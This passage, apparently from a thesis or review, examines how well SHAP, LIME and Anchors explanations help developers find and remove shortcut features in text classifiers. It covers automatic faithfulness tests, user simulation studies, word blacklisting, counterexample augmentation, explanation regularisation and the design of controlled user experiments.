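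If a high deletion score meant a good explanation, there would be no reason to use SHAP for these texts. Zhou and Shah looked for signs that the search merely exploits quirks of the measure and found few. For instance, when they deleted words in order of importance, the classifier changed its decision after they had removed 25% of the words with the searched rankings, 28% with LIME's and 36% with SHAP's. The searched rankings also kept most of their advantage when random noise shuffled the order of the words.

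They recommend the search to practitioners, and on this evidence it is a reasonable choice for finding words whose removal changes a prediction. But the result weakens the case for using deletion scores to compare explanation methods. Ranking words by what happens when they are deleted is just one definition of importance, and a method built on that definition will naturally score best. SHAP's lower score shows that Shapley values measure importance differently, but not which measure someone needs before editing the training data.

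Other measures of this kind have more obvious faults. One adds the words back from least to most important and checks whether the classifier's output rises steadily. Random rankings, which contain no information about the classifier, got the best score of all on this measure, 0.60, while SHAP scored 0.46.

### Word scores against rules

Comparing SHAP with Anchors is harder still, because SHAP gives numbers and Anchors gives a rule. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared both kinds of explanation on a support vector machine that classified IMDB film reviews. They report that explanations based on word importance were more faithful than rules.

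To test word scores, they changed some of the words and measured the correlation between the words' total score and the change in the classifier's output. When the classifier used the 1,000 most common words, the correlation was 0.78 for SHAP and 0.91 for LIME. With 100 words, it was −0.10 for SHAP and 0.94 for LIME. They could not test SHAP with 10,000 words, a normal vocabulary for a text classifier, because it needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory. The Anchors rules gave the right category 63% of the time with 1,000 words and 65% with 10,000.

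SHAP's correlation of 0.78 and Anchors' success rate of 63% measure different things, so they cannot show that SHAP is more faithful than Anchors. But the 63% is far below the 95% that Anchors normally requires on altered copies of a single review, which fits the suspicion that anchors often fail to hold for other reviews.

Cesarini and colleagues used one measure, agreement with the classifier, for both word weights and rules, but only for simple models that imitate the whole classifier. A logistic regression, which gives every word a weight, agreed with the classifier on 99% of reviews. A decision tree, which is a set of rules, agreed on 76%. The classifier was itself linear, meaning that it also added up word weights, so the logistic regression could copy it almost perfectly. Rules might do better at imitating a classifier that depends on combinations such as "not bad".

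### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also create an answer key by putting a bug into the classifier. Bastings and colleagues did this by adding the invented words #0 and #1, which occur nowhere in the data, to copies of real texts. In the simplest version, every text with #0 gets the label 0 and every text with #1 gets the label 1. In harder versions, the invented word determines the label only if another special word is present, or the order of #0 and #1 determines it. These imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means nothing without the words that follow.

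The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. To confirm that a classifier had learned the shortcut, the researchers tested it on texts whose labels depended only on the markers. Classifiers trained with the altered copies labeled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. On ordinary test data, the planted bug lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the bug.

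An explanation of a marked text should then rank the markers as the most important words. Bastings and colleagues measured how many of the top words were markers and how far down the ranking a reader would have to go to find them all. Some of the most popular methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Small choices in the calculation, which few users would think to check, could change the results a lot. The study covered LIME and several gradient-based methods, but neither SHAP nor Anchors.

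Zhou and Shah included SHAP in a similar experiment. They gave film-review sentences random labels, so that the original words were useless for predicting them. Then they planted clues to the labels by adding a single word such as "terrible" or "excellent", adding a sentence such as "Not worth the money!", or replacing common words throughout the text, so that every article became "a" in one category and "the" in the other. The table gives the share of planted clues that each method ranked at the top.

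| Planted clue | SHAP | LIME | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| One sentence | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Replaced common words | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

SHAP almost always found a single planted word. This is the best evidence that SHAP helps with debugging, because a header word like "Posting" is the same kind of shortcut. SHAP missed more of the longer clues, but the answer key for those is doubtful, because planting a sentence guarantees only that the classifier uses something in it. A classifier can recognize "This is a great movie!" from "great" alone, and an explanation that ranks "this" and "is" low may then be right.

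A looser version of this test included Anchors. Schoenegger and colleagues mixed random sentences from human-written and machine-written documents and had the detectors classify the mixtures. If a detector classifies a mixture as machine-written, the word scored as most important should come from a machine-written sentence. The top word came from the matching category 69% of the time for SHAP, 59% for Anchors, 55% for LIME and 57% for random scores. This test assumes that the detector relied on sentences from the category it chose, which is reasonable for an accurate detector but not certain.

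They also replaced the end of a document with newly generated text until the detector changed its decision. The new ending must have caused the change, so an explanation should give it more credit than the unchanged beginning. SHAP's explanations passed this check 77% of the time, LIME's 59% and Anchors' 29%. Anchors was at a disadvantage because they lowered its required precision to 0.75 and limited the number of altered copies. With its usual settings, it often failed to finish one document within an hour. They also used a version of SHAP that divides credit among groups of words before individual words, so the results may not apply to Kernel SHAP.

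Planting shortcuts is the most convincing automatic test because the right answer is at least partly known, but the planted bugs are artificial. The marker #0 always predicts its label and has no other use in the text. A real shortcut, such as the poster's name "keith", is rarer, less reliable, and mixed in with words that are legitimate evidence, so a method that finds the marker may still miss the name.

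A shortcut can also be the absence of a word, which an explanation that highlights words cannot show. In another version of their experiment, Zhou and Shah planted clues in only one category, so the classifier could recognize the other by the lack of a clue. They therefore had to leave the texts without clues out of the scoring.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

The tests described so far don't involve people reading the explanations. A simulation test checks whether people who have seen explanations can predict the model's output on new inputs, on the theory that someone who understands a classifier should be able to do this.

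This test is easy to run badly. LIME's explanations include the predicted probability, so people who see one for a test text can see the answer. People can also score well by guessing the correct label, because most classifiers are usually right. To prevent both, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, never showed explanations of the texts whose predictions people had to guess, and chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. They also required a guess on every text, which the original test of Anchors had not done. Letting people skip the hard cases makes a method whose rules apply to few texts look better than it is.

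The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, each student studied 16 film-review excerpts with the classifier's predictions, then guessed its predictions for new excerpts. The student then studied the same 16 with explanations and guessed again for the same new excerpts. In the other test, each student saw a review with the classifier's prediction and guessed what it would predict for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

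Before seeing explanations, students correctly guessed 62.7% of the model's predictions on film reviews. This rose by 1.7 points with Anchors and 1.0 with LIME, but the margins of error were more than 9 points, so either method could have usefully helped or hurt. On a table of personal data, LIME raised correct guesses about income predictions by 11.3 points. Hase and Bansal credit any improvement to the explanations, but in the first test students also saw the same examples a second time, which alone could have helped.

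One of their examples shows why an anchor can be of little use here. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". In the edited version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were different, and the classifier labelled it negative. The anchor covers only texts that contain "bittersweet", so it gave the students no information about the edited version.

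In a more interactive study, Arora and colleagues recruited 173 crowd workers and trained classifiers to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. People do only slightly better than chance at this task, so they have few preconceptions about it. Participants guessed the classifier's prediction and then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident. During training, they saw the prediction and the highlighted words change as they typed, but during testing they no longer saw the highlights.

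Explanations did not improve the guesses here either. For a BERT classifier, participants who had seen LIME's highlights guessed 56.4% of predictions correctly, compared with 57.1% for a control group that saw no explanations. More surprisingly, the same happened with a linear classifier whose exact word weights served as the explanation. Those weights fully describe the classifier, yet participants guessed 54.5% correctly with them and 53.1% without. A faithful explanation can therefore do poorly in a simulation test, perhaps because adding up dozens of small weights in one's head is too hard.

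The editing task was more sensitive. In the test phase, people in the control arm flipped the BERT classifier's prediction on 12.4% of reviews. Those who had trained with LIME flipped 7.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had trained with a global explanation flipped 31.6%. That explanation came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. It listed the 20 strongest words for each category and highlighted words in the review by their weights. Participants did pay attention to LIME, since a large share of their edits were to the words it had highlighted most strongly, but changing those words had less effect.

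Neither experiment tested SHAP. Schoenegger and colleagues compared SHAP, Anchors and LIME in a simulation test with 36 students, an average of twelve per method, using the same four steps as Hase and Bansal. With SHAP, the share of correct guesses rose from 75.5% to 77.8%, and with Anchors from 69.4% to 69.9%. Neither gain was statistically significant. With LIME, the share fell from 74.1% to 64.4%, a statistically significant drop.

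| Test | Method | Change in correct guesses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, film reviews | Anchors | +1.7 |
| Hase and Bansal, film reviews | LIME | +1.0 |
| Arora and colleagues, hotel reviews | LIME | −0.7 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues, ChatGPT detectors | SHAP | +2.3 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues, ChatGPT detectors | Anchors | +0.5 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues, ChatGPT detectors | LIME | −9.7 |

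The figure for hotel reviews is a difference between two groups, and the others compare the same people before and after. Only the last figure is statistically significant. None of these experiments showed a benefit on text, but with groups this small, an improvement of several points could easily go undetected, so the results don't establish that SHAP and Anchors do nothing for people's understanding.

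### Ratings that disagree with results

LIME lowered the students' accuracy on the ChatGPT detectors, but they liked it best. They rated how well they could understand the detector's decisions from the explanations, giving LIME 3.6 out of 5, SHAP 3.1 and Anchors 2.6. They also rated LIME highest on the other two questions, including whether the explanations would help them guess better in the next round. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that length played a part, because LIME showed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP scored every word in the document. A short list is pleasant to read, but it may suggest that the other words don't matter.

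Hase and Bansal tested whether ratings of explanations were linked to performance. Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7, then guessed the model's prediction for an edited version of the same text. On film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in correct guesses. That range allows for a modest link, but the ratings were not a reliable guide to which explanations helped.

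Cesarini and colleagues had 42 people classify film reviews with and without explanations. Anchors reduced their time the most, so the researchers ranked it the most useful of four methods. But when participants chose the explanation they trusted most, only 1 of 39 picked Anchors, while 27 picked the logistic regression, whose words made more sense to them as comments on a film. Speed is a weak measure of usefulness, since people can be wrong quickly. But participants who chose the most sensible-looking words were judging plausibility, as organisations do when they judge explanations by whether they agree with experts.

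### What is missing for someone who wants a better model

These experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and most of the neural networks in them are BERT or its close relatives. Sun describes how researchers have since adapted the word-scoring methods to larger language models that generate text, and how interest has shifted towards explanations that a model writes in sentences. Researchers have also begun to evaluate the measures of faithfulness themselves, and part of the thesis examines how reliable existing ones are when the explanation is a model's written chain of reasoning. Sun doubts that any one measure will be enough for every task.

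There is still a case for automatic tests. Sun and colleagues argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, and that an unfaithful explanation should never be used in a user study because it may hide the model's flaws. They also cite evidence that a computer can replace the human in a simulation test. In their version, a second model learns to predict the first one's output, and explanations raised its score by up to 7.9 points. This is a good reason to discard a method that cannot find a planted word, but it gives less reason to expect that the highest-scoring method will help people most. SHAP did best on most of the automatic tests of the ChatGPT detectors, but the students who used it did not improve significantly.

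Debugging also depends on how the classifier behaves after retraining, which none of these tests measures. A faithful explanation can show that "Posting" drives a prediction now, but the developer needs to know what the classifier will rely on after she removes the word and retrains, which may be "keith". Even the participants who flipped hotel reviews had learned to fool a classifier that stayed the same, which is a different skill from repairing one. An entirely faithful explanation can also prompt a harmful edit, such as banning the word "god".

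Zhou and Shah end their paper by asking for evidence of "demonstrable utility", a measurable practical difference between having an explanation and not having one. For a developer choosing between SHAP and Anchors, that difference would be in the performance of the retrained model. None of these studies let people change the training data and then retrained the classifier.

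## How does a person's edit change the retrained model?

A developer who sees "Posting" highlighted can ban the word, change the training messages, or retrain the classifier with a penalty for relying on the word. After any of these edits, the learning algorithm again fits the classifier to whatever best predicts the labels, which may be another shortcut.

### Banning a word

A program applies a blacklist by deleting the listed words, either from the training texts only or also from the new texts that the classifier receives. For a bag-of-words classifier, the two usually have the same effect, because its vocabulary comes from the training texts. A word that no longer occurs there has no weight, so the classifier skips it in new texts.

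Deleting a word at prediction time, and not only from the training data, matters more for a transformer such as BERT. BERT learned how people use "Posting" from a large collection of general text before anyone fine-tuned it (trained it further) on newsgroup messages. If the word is deleted only from the training messages, the classifier can still react to it in new ones. For example, it might treat "Posting" like "posted", which stayed in the training data. Deleting "Posting" at prediction time too guarantees that it has no direct effect.

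Deletion can also damage the text, as when a ban on "not" turns "not bad" into "bad". A ban can fail to remove a word if the program splits text only at spaces, because the program then treats "NNTP-Posting-Host:" as one word and will not find "Posting" in it.

Masking replaces a banned word with a placeholder, which keeps the other words in position. But a placeholder that stands only for "Posting" occurs in the same messages as "Posting" did, and 99% of those still belong to the atheism group, so the classifier can learn the placeholder as its new shortcut. To prevent this, the program can also replace randomly chosen words in both groups with the same placeholder, often enough that it no longer indicates either group.

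### When another word takes over

"Posting" and "Host" come from the same header line, so they usually occur together. If the developer bans only "Posting", the effect on "Host" depends on the learning algorithm.

Naive Bayes counts each word as separate evidence. Suppose "Host" and another word each favor atheism by 50 to 1, so together they favor it by 2,500 to 1. If a person bans the other word and retrains the model, "Host" still favors atheism by 50 to 1, which can outweigh a lot of text about religion.

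Many linear classifiers set all their weights together and pay a penalty for large ones, so words that always occur together share the credit. Suppose the header line ideally adds 1 to the score for atheism, and training minimizes

(1 − sum of the weights)² + 0.1 × (sum of the squared weights)

When the model can use both words, each gets a weight of 0.48, for a total of 0.95. After the ban, "Host" alone gets 0.91, so its weight almost doubles while the effect of the header barely changes.

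The developer can ban "Host" too, but a substitute can also come from outside the header, like the posters' names that Ribeiro and colleagues found. Any feature concentrated in the same group of messages can replace the banned word, including one the developer would never think to list.

### Editing the training examples

Suppose there are 1,000 training messages, half from an atheism group and half from a Christianity group. If the word "Posting" appears at the same rates as in Ribeiro and colleagues' training data, it is in 218 of the atheism messages and 2 of the Christianity messages.

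- **Relabelling** does not help here, because the labels are correct. Moving 108 of the atheism messages to Christianity would balance the word, but it would also make the arguments against God in those messages count as evidence of Christianity.
- **Removing examples** works but is expensive. To balance the word, the developer would have to delete 216 messages, or 43% of the atheism group, along with everything useful in them.
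- **Adding counterexamples** means supplying texts in which the suspect word appears with the other label. If a program writes "Posting" into 216 of the Christianity messages, the word appears equally often in both groups and no longer predicts either. It should write in the whole header line, or "Host" will remain a shortcut.

A program can also generate new examples from the words that a person marks. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe an algorithm for this called CAIPI, which repeats four steps:

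1. Train the classifier on the labelled examples and pick an unlabelled one, typically one that the classifier is unsure about.
2. Show a person the prediction and a local explanation of it. CAIPI uses LIME, but other local methods would also work.
3. Ask the person to correct the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation contains irrelevant words, ask the person to mark them.
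4. For each marked word, make a fixed number of copies of the text with the same label but with that word changed, and add them to the training data.

With five copies per word, marking three words produces 15 new examples. These copies remove the suspect word and keep the label, whereas the counterexamples above pair the word with the other label. Removing the word has little effect on naive Bayes. If each of the 218 atheism messages containing "Posting" gets one copy without it, the share of atheism messages with the word falls from 44% to 30%, but the share of Christianity messages with it stays at 0.4%.

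The copies have more effect on a support vector machine, which is trained to classify every training example correctly by a minimum margin. It must now use other evidence to classify the copies that lack "Posting". Teso and Kersting point out that if two versions of a text both lie exactly at the minimum margin, they have the same score. If the versions differ in only one word, that word must have a weight of zero.

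Their clearest result comes from images of clothing. Each image had a small added patch whose shade revealed the category in the training data but was random in the test data. A neural network trained without corrections scored 48% on the test images. Adding one altered copy of each training image as a correction raised this to 82%, and adding more copies raised it to about 85%.

Teso and Kersting also tried CAIPI on the atheism and Christianity newsgroups with the headers and footers removed. They emphasize that corrections made the explanations match a list of relevant words more closely, which does not necessarily mean that the classifier became more accurate. A simulated user made the corrections, marking every wrongly listed word and making no mistakes. Single LIME runs varied, so Teso and Kersting had to run it ten times per prediction and keep the words it listed most often.

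Some shortcuts don't depend on any particular word. BERT can learn to judge that one sentence follows from another whenever they share the same words, so it accepts "The judge paid the lawyer" as a consequence of "The lawyer paid the judge". Because blacklisting words can't fix this, *HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) shows people training examples instead of highlighted words.

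HILDIF starts from a few validation examples. For each one, it uses influence functions to estimate which training examples would most reduce the model's error if they counted for more. A person scores each of these training examples from 1 to 5 on how similar it is to the validation example, meaning whether both involve the same shortcut. For every point of the score, the program makes ten altered copies of the training example by swapping in synonyms or translating the text into another language and back. It then fine-tunes the model on these copies with their original labels.

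Zylberajch and colleagues tested BERT on pairs of sentences designed to expose three versions of this shortcut. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on pairs whose second sentence did not follow from the first, for five hand-picked validation examples with 20 training examples each. "Without human scores" means that every training example automatically got a score of 5.

| Second sentence | Original BERT | Without human scores | With human scores |
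|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses words of the first | 1.0 | 3.8 | 20.8 |
| Is an unbroken stretch of the first | 1.3 | 4.0 | 18.8 |
| Is a grammatical unit of the first | 5.7 | 32.3 | 41.6 |

The human scores helped, but all the results were still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on the first kind of pair also fell, from 99.6% to 92.7%, when the second sentence did follow.

The scores came from one expert. The researchers had picked the five validation examples because they contained the shortcut, so they already knew what the bug was. When they picked the examples at random, human scores made little or no difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a targeted data edit can change a transformer than that explanations help people find the bug.

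### Penalizing a word's importance

A developer can also leave the text alone and penalize the classifier during training for relying on certain words. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, built a tool for this. A user clicks on a highlighted word and chooses to remove or add it, either in one text or in every text that contains it. The program then retrains the classifier to minimize

classification error + distance between each marked word's importance and its target

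The target importance is 0 for a removed word and 1 for an added one. XMD calculates importance from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the word's internal representation changed slightly. XMD has to recalculate importance throughout training, which would be very slow with Kernel SHAP. An anchor is a yes-or-no rule, so training can't adjust it gradually. A developer could still use either method to find the word and then penalize its gradient.

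Lee and colleagues report that XMD improves performance on shifted test sets by up to 18%, but the largest gain in their tables is 12.5 points, or 15% of the starting score. That gain came from a classifier trained on sentences from film reviews, which went from 82.0% to 94.5% on a different collection of film reviews. The hate-speech results were mixed. On one shifted test set, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 67.9% with one version of the penalty and fell to 59.3% with another.

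No user supplied the feedback for these results. Lee and colleagues used existing annotations of the important words for the film reviews, and a list of group names such as "muslims" for hate speech. Two graduate students marked words in 50 texts, but only to compare how long each annotation method took. They needed about 60 seconds per text with XMD and 110 with ordinary annotation.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this kind of penalty more thoroughly. They used a model from the same family and trained each version 15 times from different random starting points. On film reviews, the average score was 91.0 without a penalty and between 91.1 and 93.1 with one, depending on how they measured importance. Scores without a penalty had a standard deviation of 4.4 across runs. The 82.0% that Lee and colleagues started from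 is about two standard deviations below the no-penalty average, so an unlucky starting model may account for much of Lee and colleagues' gain. This comparison is rough because one team measured accuracy and the other an F-score.

They also found that a penalty can change the explanation without changing which words the classifier uses. One version penalized the network's top-layer attention, internal weights that people often read as word importance. The match between these weights and the words people had marked rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100, but the match measured by another explanation method hardly changed (58.5 to 58.4). The classifier could still use the other words in its lower layers, where the penalty did not apply.

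Gradient-based importance was harder to evade, but the ordinary penalty barely changed it. When Ferreira and colleagues forced it to match the marked words, the average score on film reviews dropped from 91.0 to 75.8. A developer who trains with a penalty should therefore check the new model with an explanation method other than the one she penalized.

### How firmly an edit takes hold

Of the classifiers discussed here, a bag-of-words model is the easiest to edit, because its list of weights shows whether a banned word is gone. The remaining risk is that the retrained model will rely on a correlated word instead.

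A fine-tuned transformer is harder to edit because its knowledge of a word or pattern is spread across the network and comes partly from earlier training. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared several ways to make BERT rely less on shortcuts such as overlapping words. The most effective method trained BERT alongside a small model that saw only the shortcuts, and gave some training examples more weight than others. This raised accuracy on deliberately misleading sentence pairs by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by at most 1.2 points. Another method erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to the shortcuts. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by about 15 points, which suggests that the erased directions also carried useful information. The same problem applies to tools such as FIND, which let people disable some of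 a network's internal features.

When a language model classifies texts from a prompt alone, the developer has no labelled examples to edit, but she can still delete a word from every input or write an instruction to ignore it. Such instructions seem to be a weak form of editing. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on reviews that contained a misleading clue to the sentiment, then tested it on reviews in which the clue pointed the wrong way. An instruction at prediction time that discouraged using the clue helped only slightly. Surprisingly, an instruction during training that encouraged using the clue recovered most of the lost accuracy.

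*SpurLens* (2025) reports a similar failure. None of five prompting strategies substantially reduced the models' reliance on a misleading clue, including one that named the clue. The models were interpreting images, so the result is weaker evidence about text.

Changing the model's internal computation at prediction time has a larger but still partial effect. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) studies language models that identify diseases from clinical notes. Swapping a single gender word changed the answer about hypertension in 53.5% of cases, although gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The paper's correction reduced this to 38.0%. For diabetes, the figure fell from 35.1% to 21.5%.

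One advantage of a prompted model that hasn't been trained on the newsgroup labels is that it has had less opportunity to learn to associate the word "Posting" with atheism.

### Editing the wrong word

These edits can work as intended and still harm the classifier if the person chose the wrong word. One reason people choose the wrong word is that they misread highlights. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 150 review sentences to each of 50 crowd workers. They colored the words at random intensities and asked the workers to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model.

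Each word's color showed its importance, but other features of the text also influenced the 7,500 importance ratings. People rated short words lower and words with strong sentiment higher. An editor might therefore overlook "Re" in a newsgroup message even if it has the same color as a longer word. Showing importance as bars instead of colors removed the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues also adjusted the colors to compensate for drift in people's ratings during the experiment.

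People also reject words that look wrong but are useful. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon reviews. "Problems" was evidence of a positive review, because satisfied customers write phrases such as "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" was evidence of a negative review, because people mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

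Qu and colleagues asked 300 crowd workers about words like these. Leaving out any one of the words significantly lowered the classifier's performance. Participants who saw only the word chose the right sentiment half the time, as if they were guessing. They chose the right sentiment and also said that the classifier should use the word in only 25% of their answers. Such people would probably ban many useful words if they were editing a blacklist.

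People did best when they saw how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews, together with either example reviews or common phrases containing it. The counts alone also improved their judgments, but people did not find the counts particularly helpful or trustworthy.

When an editor is looking for shortcuts, the counts alone could even be harmful. An editor who learns that 99% of the messages with "Posting" belong to the atheism class may conclude that the word is excellent evidence and keep it. The example texts distinguish the two cases, because "problems" appears in a sentence about the product and "Posting" appears in a header. Removing the word and retraining can show whether it is a shortcut only if the developer has a shifted test set.

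### Testing a word before banning it

UNMASK provides a more direct test. The system looks for shortcuts automatically, but a developer could apply its two checks to a word she found with SHAP or Anchors.

The first check uses texts in which the suspect word points to the wrong label. For a word that suggests atheism, these are the Christianity messages that contain it. If the classifier relies on the word, it should misclassify these messages more often than Christianity messages without the word. The statistic is

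z = (r₁ − r₀) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ]

Here n₁ messages contain the word and n₀ do not. The classifier assigns a share r₁ of the first set to atheism, a share r₀ of the second, and a share r of the two sets combined. Suppose 100 Christianity messages contain "keith" and the classifier assigns 30 of them to atheism, compared with 45 of the 900 without the name. The rates are 30% and 5%, so z is about 9. A z above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

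This check works less well for very strong shortcuts. In the earlier example, only two Christianity messages contained "Posting", too few to test. The developer would have to add the word to more Christianity messages and see whether the predictions change.

A high z does not prove that the word causes the errors, because messages with "keith" may differ in other ways. So in the second check, one language model rewrites each text to remove the suspect pattern while keeping its meaning, and another reviews the result. UNMASK then measures the average change in the classifier's probability for the suspect label. It confirms a shortcut only if the probability falls by more than a small threshold and the fall is statistically significant. In an audit of 100 rewritten texts, 94 still had the correct label.

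The word "problems" might fail the first check, since the classifier could easily mistake a negative review containing "problems" for a positive one. It would probably pass the second, because the classifier should still call the review positive if "no problems so far" becomes "works perfectly so far". Removing "Posting" from a newsgroup message would not change its meaning but could change the prediction.

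Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns associated with the labels in a collection of sentence pairs. The second check confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, so a ban that is useful for one model may be pointless for another. The pattern most strongly associated with the labels was not confirmed for either model. Removing it still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, but it was rare, so there may have been too few examples to confirm a real effect.

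On two sets of film reviews, the system first picked out patterns made of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". All 13 patterns that occurred often enough to test passed the second check. Retraining BERT to rely less on such patterns in one of the sets barely changed accuracy (91.9%, compared with 92.1%). These results come from one model and one training run.

The second check measures the effect of a whole rewrite. When a text contains several suspect patterns, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the check can exaggerate the effect of any one pattern. It can also flag legitimate evidence. On online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, it confirmed ten patterns for both models. Some were words for religions and ethnic groups, which should not count as evidence of toxicity by themselves. But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid",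 and a developer who banned those would lose some of the best evidence that a comment is toxic.

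## How should participants, comparison groups and tasks be chosen?

In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a seminar on evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) recommend testing explanations by comparing the improvement people achieve with and without them. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) criticizes earlier work on text classifiers for not showing whether participants would have done as well without an explanation.

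A study of SHAP and Anchors could use the classifier that separates atheism messages from Christianity messages. Researchers would randomly assign participants to groups that differ only in the explanations they see. Every group would have 40 minutes with the same 20 messages, the classifier's predictions and the correct labels. Participants would write a blacklist or edit the training data. The researchers would then retrain the classifier and score it on web pages that no participant has seen.

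### The comparison groups

| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| SHAP | The six words in each message with the largest SHAP values |
| Anchors | The anchor for each message |
| Random highlights | Randomly chosen words in each message |
| Global word list | One list of the 20 strongest words for each category |

The control group must see the predictions as well as the messages. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticize an earlier study of five anesthesiologists for lacking such a control. The doctors judged a patient's risk of low blood oxygen either with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation, or with neither. They did better with both, but the prediction alone might have been enough to produce the improvement. SHAP values also reveal some information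 about the classifier's probability, so every group should see that probability too.

Earlier research has also given different kinds of explanation to separate groups. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes a debugging study with four versions of the same software. One version explained the program's logic, one its output, one both and one neither.

The random highlights test whether any highlighting would prompt useful edits. Colored words may make people read more closely and so notice a strange header, even if the colors are meaningless. If this group does as well as the SHAP group, the particular words that SHAP picks don't matter. To make the two displays look alike, a program can shuffle a message's SHAP values among its words. In a message of 100 different words, any one word then has a 6% chance of being among the six highlighted. Anchors usually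 highlights fewer words than SHAP, so half of this group should see random highlights in the format of an anchor. The researchers should warn everyone before the study that some groups will see unhelpful highlights, and tell participants afterwards which kind they saw.

The global word list condition tests whether people need local explanations at all. In the hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues, participants who trained with such a list and matching highlights were the best at flipping BERT's predictions. Those who trained with the highlights but not the list flipped 21.3%, about halfway between the best group and the control group. The list may therefore account for about half of the benefit, although groups of 25 are too small to establish this. If the list works as well as SHAP for debugging, a developer can read 40 words instead of 20 explanations.

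For a linear classifier, the list comes from the classifier's own weights. For BERT, it can come from a linear model that imitates BERT. The linear model used by Arora and colleagues matched BERT on 88.2% of about 13,700 extra hotel reviews, so the list approximated BERT's behavior well but not exactly.

### Random edits

Edits that seem useful might work for reasons unrelated to the participant's judgment. For example, if a classifier has too many features for its training data, removing words could help regardless of which words are removed. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) used a control for this that needs no extra participants.

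Bender and colleagues' method alters an image until the classifier changes its prediction. A "teacher", either a person or a program, then judges whether the alteration changed the feature that defines the category or only a shortcut. The researchers use that judgment to determine how to add the altered image to the training data, then retrain the classifier. To check that the judgments mattered, they added a random teacher that accepted or discarded each altered image with equal probability.

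One experiment compared the teachers on pictures of a square, where a classifier could use the brightness of the background as a shortcut for the brightness of the square. A human teacher and two kinds of program with privileged information all improved the classifier. The random teacher reduced the classifier's performance to chance, so the improvement did not come merely from adding more images.

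If a participant blacklists words, a program can ban the same number of words, chosen at random from the messages the participant saw, and retrain the classifier. The random words should be about as common as the participant's, because banning a word that occurs only twice has almost no effect. The program can repeat this hundreds of times to measure how much the score varies by chance.

Banning words at random will probably do much less damage than the random teacher, which filled the training data with confusing labels. Ten random words out of a vocabulary of thousands rarely matter much. Relabelling at random is closer to what Bender and colleagues did and could do as much damage.

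A second version bans words chosen at random from those that SHAP highlighted. If this improves the classifier as much as the participants' choices do, SHAP highlighted the right words but the participants added nothing, and a program could do the debugging alone.

### How a more realistic design changed a result

Amarasinghe and colleagues give the best evidence that such choices can determine what a study finds. They repeated a 2021 experiment in which Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review online purchases with and without explanations of a model's fraud score. Jesus and colleagues had attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to the explanations.

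The same three analysts took part again, with transactions from the same merchant that they had not seen before. Amarasinghe and colleagues made several changes:

- In the original, half of the transactions were fraudulent. The new study kept the real rate among the transactions that analysts review, which was 15%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work, instead of having to accept or reject it.
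- The main outcome was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, which takes account of the size of each purchase and the cost of each kind of error. The original had used measures such as accuracy.
- Two new conditions showed randomly chosen features and plainly irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.
- Each condition had 500 transactions instead of 200 or 300.

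| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and fraud score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

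The benefit of explanations disappeared, as neither SHAP nor LIME differed significantly from the fraud score alone in revenue lost or accuracy. SHAP also made the analysts about 16 seconds slower per decision. A third method, TreeInterpreter, slowed them down too, without improving their decisions. Yet with real explanations, the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure of rose by more than 10 percentage points.

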